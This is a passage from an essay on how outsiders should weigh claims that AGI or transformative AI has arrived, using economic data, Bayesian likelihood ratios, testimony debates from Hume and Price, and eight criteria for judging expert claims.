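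A survey that Halperin helped run found that most groups, from the public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. Interest rates seem to fit that view. The public and professional forecasters have underestimated AI's recent progress on benchmarks, so they could be wrong about growth too, although predicting what companies will do with AI is a different skill.

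### How long electric motors took

Believers have a better reply to the productivity figures, which is that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that people puzzled by the small economic effect of computers should look at the history of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

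David blamed much of the delay on existing factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building new factories, and scrapping an old one that still worked made little sense.

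Someone looking at American productivity in 1895 could have wrongly concluded that electricity was overrated. A company that gives its staff a chatbot without changing any procedures is like the factory with one big motor. If AI follows the same path as electricity, we should expect productivity growth of 2.1% at this stage, even if AI eventually matters as much.

This defence has two limits. First, most new technologies with small early effects never have large ones, so a believer who relies on the delay should say how long it will last and what would count as failure. Second, the defence explains the productivity figures much better than the interest rates. Investors don't have to wait for factories to change. If they expected a boom in the 2030s, they would already be saving less, and ten-year rates should already be higher. The comparison with electricity reconciles a forecast of transformation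 with low interest rates only if the boom is more than ten years away, investors can't see it coming, or something like Maresca's model is true.

### Which arrival claims these data affect

The figures count most heavily against the claim that AI is already transforming the American economy. If it were, productivity growth would be well outside its normal range, and it is not. There is also evidence against the claim that the transformation is certain to show up within a few years, but it is only moderate because it depends on investors having good judgement and on the Ramsey rule applying to AI.

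A more careful speaker could say that AI will matter as much as electricity but that companies need another 20 years to reorganise around it. The productivity figures and ten-year interest rates can do little to refute this. They also don't settle whether a laboratory has something remarkable that it hasn't released.

Economic evidence barely weakens claims that AGI exists, because those claims are about ability. Brockman could be right about Astra while productivity grows at 2.1%. But a speaker who relies on this distinction between ability and economic effect can't also tell investors or governments that the economic transformation has arrived.

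## How far should a statement move a listener's belief?

Most people who hear that AGI has arrived have only the speaker's word for it, with no test results or bond yields to consult. They have to decide how much that word should raise their belief in the claim. Philosophers debated the same question about reports of miracles in the eighteenth century.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed believing a report of an extraordinary event only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the speaker was lying or mistaken. He would accept that the whole earth had been dark for eight days if authors in every language and travellers from every country agreed on it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth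 had returned from the grave to rule for three more years, even if her doctors and all of Parliament said so.

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied in 1767 that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. The odds against any particular lottery ticket are enormous before the draw, yet one ordinary report is enough to convince us which ticket won. Stigler (2018) finds in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price wrote about half of the essay on probability published under Thomas Bayes's name, and did so to refute Hume.

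Price also saw that the same report can deserve belief when one person makes it but not when another does. Some friends bet that a certain number will be drawn first. If a man who knows about the bet reports that number, they will doubt him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The stranger probably has no reason to name that number unless it was drawn.

In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman worked out when an event's improbability should count against a report. In one of his examples, a witness who misreports one lottery draw in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. The announcement is 90% likely to be right, however many tickets there are, because a mistaken witness could have named any losing ticket and would seldom have picked 79. In another example, an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who mistakes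 the colour one time in ten reports a white ball. The chance that the ball was white is 1 in 112, because nearly every draw is black and every mistake about a black ball produces the report "white".

An arrival claim is more like the urn, because an insider who wrongly thinks AI has crossed the threshold can make only one false announcement, that transformative AI has arrived. Much of the industry has also bet on that announcement, so Price's friends would be wary of it.

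Earman is scathing about Hume's rule. On the reading he thinks most defensible, the rule is to believe a report if, having heard it, we think the event more likely than not. Nobody would disagree, but this does not help anyone work out how likely the event is. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, objects to this "abusive and merciless attack" on Hume. Whoever is right about Hume, a listener needs to consider both how probable the event was beforehand and how easily the report could have arisen if it were false.

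### The likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI, under some fixed definition, has arrived. Then an executive who owns shares in an AI company announces that AGI has arrived. The listener thinks there is a 90% chance the executive would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, since the announcement helps the company either way.

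Imagine 1,000 listeners in this position. AGI has arrived for 100 of them, and 90 of those hear the announcement. It has not arrived for the other 900, but 540 of them hear the announcement anyway. So the announcement is true for 90 of the 630 listeners who hear it, or about 14%.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Call the claim C and the statement S. The probability that C is true and the speaker makes the statement is P(C) × P(S | C), where P(S | C) means the probability of the statement if the claim is true. The probability that C is false and the speaker makes the statement anyway is P(not C) × P(S | not C). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds on C for someone who has heard the statement:

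P(C | S) / P(not C | S) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | not C)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the statement (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). The listener began with odds of 1 to 9. The executive's likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, again a probability of about 14%.

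A statement against the speaker's interest can move belief much further. Under the last version of the AGI clause, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights by agreeing that OpenAI had built AGI. Suppose the probability that it would agree was 0.3 if OpenAI had built AGI and 0.03 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and Microsoft's agreement would raise a listener's belief from 10% to about 53%. Microsoft is less likely than the executive to make the claim, whether or not it is true, but only the ratio matters. For the same reason, a costly signal is good evidence of what a speaker believes.

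The chance of a false announcement also limits how far the executive's statement can move a listener. If someone would announce AGI 60% of the time when it had not arrived, their announcement has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.67, because the probability of announcing it when it had arrived cannot exceed 1. That raises the listener's belief from 10% to at most 16%. Being a brilliant engineer raises this limit only if it makes false announcements less likely.

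### Five executives, one demonstration

If five such executives make the same announcement independently, the listener can multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total, which raises belief from 10% to about 46%. The announcements are independent if, once we know whether AGI has arrived, hearing one doesn't change how likely the others are.

Earman shows that independent witnesses can together provide strong evidence even if they are not right most of the time, as long as each is somewhat more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Thirteen independent executives, each 1.5 times as likely to say transformative AI has arrived if it has as if it has not, would raise a listener's belief that it has arrived from 10% to more than 95%.

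But all five executives may have formed their opinion at the same demonstration. Suppose it would convince all five with probability 0.9 if AGI had arrived and 0.6 if it had not, that it would otherwise convince none of them, and that anyone convinced would say so. Then hearing five statements is exactly as probable as hearing one, whether or not AGI has arrived. The listener should therefore stop at 14%, or go slightly higher if some of the executives have also tried the model on their own work.

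Earman faces this problem with alien abductions. Many Americans say aliens have abducted them, and his formula seems to imply that enough such reports should convince him. He replies that the reports are not independent, because the witnesses describe similar aliens and medical examinations after seeing the same television programmes. He writes that hundreds of millions of such witnesses would not persuade him, but pieces of a flying saucer would. A listener has a similar reason to prefer one result that outsiders can check over fifty more opinions from the same laboratory.

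### Who gets heard

The public hears from whichever insiders speak up, not from a random sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory has 5,000 employees, and that each has a 1% chance of publicly announcing AGI if it has arrived and a 0.1% chance if it has not. If a listener picked one employee in advance and that person made the announcement, the likelihood ratio would be 10, as good as Microsoft's. But even if AGI has not arrived, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of the 5,000 will announce it. News that some employee has done so therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.007 and should barely change the listener's belief.

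The number of employees who speak up is far more informative than a single statement. In this example, about 50 would speak up if AGI had arrived and about five if it had not, and the evidence starts to favour the claim at about 20. Someone who has heard from only three should become less confident that AGI has arrived, because many more would be expected to speak up if it had. People who read about Vahid Kazemi's post in December 2024 learned very little from it unless they also knew how many of his colleagues at OpenAI agreed.

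Real employees also keep quiet because of their contracts or to avoid trouble, so their silence is usually weaker evidence than in this example. How much a listener can infer from silence depends on how likely the person was to speak. The executive in the earlier example would stay silent with probability 0.1 if AGI had arrived and 0.4 if it had not, so silence would lower the listener's belief from 10% to under 3%. Microsoft would probably have said nothing in either case, so its silence would lower belief only to about 7%. The lack of an AGI claim in Anthropic's prospectus is closer to the Microsoft case, because lawyers would have wanted to leave the claim out even if staff believed it.

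Dissent from someone with similar access can cancel a claim's effect on a listener's belief. On 6 September 2026, three days after Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. If an executive is half as likely to say this when AGI has already arrived as when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying that by the ratio of 1.5 for Brockman's statement gives 0.75, which puts the listener's belief just below 8%, lower than before either executive spoke. This assumes that the two executives meant the same thing by AGI, which they may not have.

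### One word, several probabilities

Siegler notes that Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing. Because the term is so vague, a listener needs a separate probability for each meaning that matters. In this table, which is also illustrative, an executive would announce AGI with probability 0.9 if AI met the easiest definition and 0.6 if it did not.

| What "AGI" means | Belief before | Chance of the statement if true | Chance of the statement if false | Belief after |
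|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a typical skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 5% | 0.9 | 0.71 | About 6% |
| Is already transforming the economy | 1% | 0.9 | 0.72 | Just over 1% |

The same announcement moves the first belief by ten points and hardly affects the others. If AI matches skilled adults at most tasks but can't do most valuable work, the executive would still announce AGI in good faith, so the announcement is quite likely even if the harder definitions are not met. A listener who becomes fairly confident of AGI in the easiest sense may then mistakenly plan as if the hardest definition had been met.

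News reports can overstate an insider's claim before it reaches the listener. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) said in its summary of the launch that OpenAI had declared Astra past the AGI threshold, and added the definition from OpenAI's charter. Brockman's remarks were hedged and included no definition. Hume worried that testimony loses force each time someone passes it on, so the report was weaker evidence than the remarks themselves, even though it made a stronger claim.

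### The case for deferring to insiders

Insiders have watched their models succeed and fail for months, and some have used systems that nobody outside has seen. A listener who has done neither might reasonably adopt their opinion. A well-known theorem seems to support this.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things, their current probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, even if they share none of their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

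An example adapted from Aumann's paper shows how this can happen. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and it is 1. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. Both want to know the probability that the number is 1 or 4.

Alice knows that the number is 1 or 2, so she says one half. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. Bob's answer rules out 4, but Alice knew that already, so she repeats "one half". If the number had been 3 or 4, she would now know that it was 3 and would have said zero. Bob can therefore work out from her repeated answer that the number is 1 or 2, so he changes his own answer to one half.

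Aaronson asked in *The Complexity of Agreement* whether such conversations might take impossibly long. He found that the number of messages needed depends on how closely the two people want to agree, not on how much they know. The theorem implies that if Alice thinks something is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 5% likely, she should expect him, on average, to move to 90% when she tells him her estimate. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". On this view, an outsider who hears Brockman's opinion and still disagrees is ignoring evidence.

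But the theorem's conditions are demanding. Aumann pointed out that the two people must trust each other, and that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four more assumptions hidden in his proof, including that both people know they started from the same prior and that each knows the other updates correctly on evidence. However, *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that people still can't disagree much when common knowledge is slightly weakened.

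Arrival claims differ substantially from the ideal case, in which two people honestly share their probabilities and revise them in response to each other. An executive on a podcast may be selling something and doesn't hear the listener's probability, so the listener gets no revised answer to learn from. An insider who has studied the best evidence against the claim and still makes it should therefore move the listener's belief more than several insiders who have never been asked about that evidence.

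### How much more do insiders know?

Even an honest opinion doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who tosses it once and gets heads should think the chance of heads on the next toss is two thirds. So should someone who tosses it 40 times and gets 27 heads. A listener who has tossed the same coin ten times and got three heads should think the chance is one third. On hearing the other person's "two thirds", the listener should move to 38% if it rests on one toss and to 60% if it rests on 40.

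In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Redwood Research, spring 2026), Buck and Anders guess that working at a leading laboratory is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. Insiders used to have a longer lead on some models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner, but the lead could grow again if one laboratory used AI to pull far ahead and saw no need to release its best work.

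This guess is about information that helps make AI safe, and Buck has many friends at the AI labs, so an ordinary reader is probably further behind. But if 2.5 months is roughly right, well-connected outsiders knew by late November what OpenAI's staff had known about Astra at its launch. By then, those outsiders had little reason to defer to the staff about Astra, but they still had some reason to defer about unreleased models.

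More private evidence also does not help if everyone who has it misreads it in the same way, as the programmers in METR's first trial tended to when they judged their own speed. Averaging more of their opinions would not have corrected the error, so a shared bias has the same effect as the shared demonstration.

Insiders' statements still deserve some weight. Their forecasts of AI progress have been better than the public's, and an outsider with no data should normally accept an honest insider's answer to a question that can be settled by counting.

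### Which of the numbers are guesses?

Some statements should move a listener's belief much more than others. This table gives the listener's belief after a statement, for different starting beliefs and likelihood ratios.

| Belief before | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 32% | 39% | 56% | 81% |
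| 50% | 52% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

The conclusion about the self-interested executive holds fairly well under different estimates of how likely the executive would be to make the announcement if it were false. If that chance is 0.8 instead of 0.6, belief rises from 10% to 11% instead of 14%. Even if it is only 0.3, belief rises only to 25%.

The 53% for a statement against interest is much less reliable, because it depends on the small chance that someone would make such a statement falsely. If that chance is 0.1 instead of 0.03, belief rises only to 25%, and if it is 0.01, belief rises to 77%. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance in a situation that has never happened. Guesses about independence matter almost as much, since the result for the five executives can be 14% or 46% depending on them.

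A speaker's past behaviour can improve some of these guesses. Elon Musk had been announcing the singularity since January 2026 and would probably have announced it again in July whatever had happened, so his ratio is close to 1. Altman denied in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI, so he evidently does not claim it at every opportunity. His later statement would deserve a somewhat higher ratio if he had kept to one definition.

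A listener's starting belief matters most when the likelihood ratio is low. If two listeners start at 1% and 50% and hear the same executive, they end at 1.5% and 60%, so they will still disagree about AGI even if they trust the speaker equally. Only other evidence, such as outside tests, can bring them closer together. Nobody should start at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Price mentions a king of Siam who had never seen ice and refused to believe what Europeans told him about the effect of cold on water. If he was certain that ice could not exist, no number of honest travellers could have changed his mind.

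## Which criteria separate strong claims from weak ones?

An announcement deserves more weight the harder it would have been for the speaker to make if it were false, and people outside the field have to judge that without understanding all the evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examined five kinds of evidence such a novice might use when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

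A novice can't check many of the premises in a technical argument. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching two experts debate, for instance by noticing that one rebuts every objection and the other rebuts none. The expert who rebuts the objections probably knows more, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

Counting experts is riskier. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. He shows why by splitting the likelihood ratio for two agreeing experts into two factors. If C is the claim, and S₁ and S₂ are the two experts' statements that it is true, the combined ratio is:

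[P(S₁ | C) / P(S₁ | not C)] × [P(S₂ | S₁ and C) / P(S₂ | S₁ and not C)]

The second factor is 1 if the second expert is just as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one, so their agreement leaves the odds unchanged. This applies to a blind follower who always agrees, and also to someone who agrees 40% of the time whether the claim is true or false. If a critical colleague would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, their agreement doubles the odds.

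Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when people are good at choosing whom to trust, because the fact that they follow someone is then evidence that this person is reliable, even if they never check the claim themselves. This evidence is weaker when people don't choose freely whom to follow, as when employees follow their chief executive.

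Goldman's evidence on interests includes a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

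### When the experts share an employer

Goldman's methods work best when the experts differ in ways a novice can see. If two people at OpenAI both say AGI has arrived, they probably gain in similar ways from being believed, so the novice can't simply trust the one with less at stake. They may have watched the same demonstrations and may base their arguments on the company's unpublished results. The people best qualified to rate them are mostly their colleagues, their competitors or people who might want a job there. None of these people can have a track record of recognising AGI.

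Goldman saw part of this problem. He warns that novices have more trouble spotting a bias shared by a whole field than a single expert's bias, and that researchers competing for funding may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Asking a rival laboratory helps a little, since its staff would enjoy finding fault with OpenAI, but they too benefit if the public thinks AI is powerful.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. An outsider judging a claim that transformative AI has arrived can do some of both by looking at how the speaker made the claim and how it has been tested. This often takes no technical knowledge. For example, a listener can find out whether a company set its threshold before it saw the result by comparing two dates.

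### Eight criteria

A strong claim has a threshold fixed in advance, because someone who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that those results meet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted on 12 November 2026: does the code compile, does it establish the formal theorem, does that theorem mean the same as the version mathematicians state in words, and does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed all four checks. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine Lean's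 ordinary numbers and then "prove" something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who defines AGI after seeing what a model can do has the same freedom, so a listener should ask what the speaker said beforehand would count as failure.

The claim should also specify the model, its tools and the test conditions so that others can repeat or dispute the test. The harness alone can change a score substantially, as when Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The claim should include the number of attempts too, so that readers can work out how often the system failed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent therefore failed on 97% of them.

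A real effect normally becomes clearer as measurement improves. Langmuir describes how believers in mitogenetic rays began by watching onion roots bend and later used photoelectric cells, but the rays always remained barely detectable. A claimed AI ability can be judged similarly, by whether it survives longer, more realistic tests and more careful marking. Much of GPT-5.5's apparent skill at freelance work disappeared when people, rather than an AI judge, marked the work.

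A blind test guards against the tester's expectations, and a held-out test, which uses problems the system has never seen, guards against leaked answers. In Benveniste's laboratory, according to Rousseau, whenever an untreated sample showed more of the effect than a treated one, staff assumed they had made a mistake and counted again. People who don't know which sample is which can't do that. Leaks can mislead even careful people. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a paper published in 1977. A claim is stronger if neither the model nor whoever marked its work could have known the answer.

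A check from someone with nothing to gain is harder to get than it sounds. In May 2026, OpenAI published its solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in a plane, and nine leading mathematicians commented on it in a companion paper. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, called it "a really impressive piece of work". In July he announced that he was taking a job at OpenAI. His verdict was surely sincere, and other mathematicians could read the proof for themselves, but anyone relying only on his opinion would want to know about the job.

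The people checking should also use different methods from the claimant and from each other. Lean's release notes describe bugs in its kernel, some of which could affect a check unless the user also ran a checker written by someone else. For the Riemann proof, volunteers ran several checkers in different programming languages, two of which come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that employs Alpöge, but this isn't a worry because dozens of other people also compiled the code. So the listener should ask who did the checking, who pays them and what they did differently.

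Claimants usually know better than anyone where their claims are weakest, so their own published attempts to refute them are valuable evidence. Benveniste's group had an obvious test, because white blood cells that were really reacting to the diluted allergen should have released histamine. Rousseau writes that the group could not find any at high dilutions and ignored that line of study. An AI company could look for ordinary jobs that its model can't do and publish the list. What is the best evidence the speaker has published against their own claim?

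What speakers do and spend should also fit their claim, though this is better evidence of sincerity than of truth. Pons and Fleischmann said they had put $100,000 of their own money into cold fusion, and they probably did believe in it. A listener can ask what the speaker is doing that would make no sense if the claim were false. OpenAI did well on this test in September 2026 for its claim about Astra's hacking abilities, though not for its remarks about AGI. Axios reports that after designating the model as "critical" for hacking, the company limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

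Finally, a speaker's record of correcting errors shows whether listeners would find out if the current claim were wrong. The relevant facts are what the speaker got wrong before, who found the mistake, and what the speaker changed afterwards. After the false Erdős claim of October 2025, the OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. Seven months later, the company published its next big Erdős result with comments from outside mathematicians, and that change of practice matters more than the admission. Someone with no known mistakes may never have said anything that others could check.

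### The criteria applied to eight claims

The table rates each claim on what an outsider could have found out early on, before most of these questions were settled. "Mixed" means the evidence pointed both ways, and a dash means that the criterion did not apply or that nobody could yet tell.

| Claim and date | Threshold in advance | System and conditions | Clearer with better measurement | Blind or held-out test | Disinterested check | Own attempt to refute | Conduct and costs | Corrects errors |
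|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays, August 1904 | No | Yes | No | No | Mixed | No | Yes | – |
| Cold fusion, May 1989 | Partly | No | No | No | Mixed | No | Partly | Partly |
| LK-99, early August 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Mixed | No | Partly | – |
| Wright brothers, December 1905 | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | No | No | – |
| Erdős claim, October 2025 | Partly | Partly | – | No | No | No | No | – |
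| 2026 proofs (Riemann), 21 November | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| "AGI era", September 2026 | No | No | Mixed | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Astra "critical" for hacking, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

LK-99 gets a "yes" for its threshold because physicists had long agreed on what a superconductor must do. The Riemann proof gets a "yes" for attempted refutation because Alpöge used Lean to check every step.

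OpenAI made the hacking designation and the "AGI era" claim about the same model in the same week, but the designation is much stronger. OpenAI had defined the "critical" level before it built Astra. The Next Web (2026) describes the level as the ability to find unknown flaws in hardened systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI also tried to rule this ability out and failed. The outside check was weak, however. Brockman said that the US government had looked at Astra before its release and not asked for changes, but The Next Web points out that an executive order from June merely lets developers offer agencies early access, for up to 30 days.

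Brockman left the date of the "AGI era" to be decided in hindsight, as Gizmodo also reported, which is nearly the opposite of setting a threshold in advance. His statement is rated "partly" on held-out tests because Astra did very well on games it had not seen before, and "mixed" on measurement because Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a broader index of benchmarks.

### Errors in both directions

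Someone who applied these criteria strictly in December 1905 would have rejected the Wright brothers' claim to have flown. The brothers had published no photographs or technical data, almost nobody outside Dayton had checked their claim, they had not tried to refute it themselves, and they were as secretive as a fraud would have been. The same person would have given N-rays credit for a detailed method and for the reputation Blondlot was risking. A hurried reader might also have counted the many papers that claimed to confirm the rays.

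The Wrights and Blondlot each clearly passed two criteria, so adding up the points would hardly have separated the true claim from the false one. They differed in which criteria they passed. Everyone knew what counted as flying, and the Wrights' flights had become much longer, whereas Blondlot's effect never got any stronger.

It also matters why a claim fails a criterion. The Wrights did badly on outside checks mostly because hardly anybody had asked before Scientific American wrote to their witnesses. If an easy check is missing, the sensible response is to make it. A claimant who refuses the check, as Blondlot did, gives listeners a much better reason for disbelief than one who was never asked.

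A claim can also meet most of the criteria and still be false. In September 2011, the OPERA physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Their claim would have met at least five of the eight criteria, including a blind analysis and a serious attempt to refute their own result, but no disinterested party had checked it with a different clock. That criterion deserves extra weight when a claim depends on a single instrument, which for a claim about AI might be one company's private benchmark.

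The table does not independently test the criteria, because they come largely from the same cases and anyone filling it in now knows how six of the eight cases turned out. Hindsight can change a "partly" to a "no" without anyone noticing. With so few cases, even useless criteria can look good. If coin tosses decided the answers for eight criteria, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one criterion sorted the six settled cases perfectly into true and false. In a proper test, several people would independently score new claims on the day they were announced, then compare the scores with what happened. Until someone does that, the reasons behind the criteria support them better than the table does.

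### Believing a claim and preparing for it

Even a claim that does badly on these criteria may deserve some action. Unlike the decision to believe the claim, the decision to prepare for it depends on more than the evidence, including the resources preparation would take and the losses it would prevent.

Suppose a translation agency hears that AI can now do nearly all of its work as well as its staff can. Its managers weigh the evidence and put the chance that this is true at 15%. They could spend $50,000 to test current models on old jobs and plan how to retrain staff. If the claim is true, this head start would save $1 million. The expected benefit is 15% of $1 million, or $150,000, which leaves $100,000 after subtracting the $50,000 cost.

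They could instead dismiss most of their translators immediately. Suppose doing so would gain them $8 million if the claim is true and cost them $4 million in lost clients and rehiring if it is false. The expected gain is 15% of $8 million, or $1.2 million, and the expected loss is 85% of $4 million, or $3.4 million. On average, the agency would lose $2.2 million.

| Step | Result if true | Result if false | Average result at 15% | Worth taking above |
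|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and plan | +$950,000 | −$50,000 | +$100,000 | 5% |
| Dismiss most translators | +$8 million | −$4 million | −$2.2 million | 33% |

The managers can consistently say that the claim is probably false and spend the $50,000 anyway. The tests also produce evidence before the agency does anything it can't undo. If the models fail on most of the old jobs, the 15% may fall to 2%, and if they do well, it may rise above the 33% at which dismissals would become worthwhile.

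Outsiders can easily mistake such preparation for belief. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and it didn't have to think the ability was more likely than not to do so. Likewise, a government can set up a task force on superintelligence without believing that superintelligence exists, so the task force is not further evidence for an insider's claim.

A serious objection to this reasoning is that it rewards alarm. Someone who can't offer better evidence can still get people to act by describing a bigger disaster. Even at a 1.5% chance instead of 15%, the $50,000 is worth spending if the managers think it would save them more than about $3.3 million. Alarmists are also common. If the agency responded to twenty such warnings a year, it would spend $1 million, and its staff would soon stop taking any of them seriously.

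The agency can partly defend itself by estimating its possible losses from its own accounts instead of taking the speaker's figure, choosing preparations that would help with several different warnings, and setting a date for dropping them if nothing has happened. These defences work much less well when the warning is about human extinction, because no accounts show the size of that loss and almost any probability can seem to justify almost any expense. In that case, listeners should at least get their estimate of the probability from someone other than the person describing the disaster.

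Ignoring every claim that is less than 50% likely would stop rewarding people for raising alarm, but it would reward false reassurance. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would only have to persuade the public that a danger was less than 50% likely.
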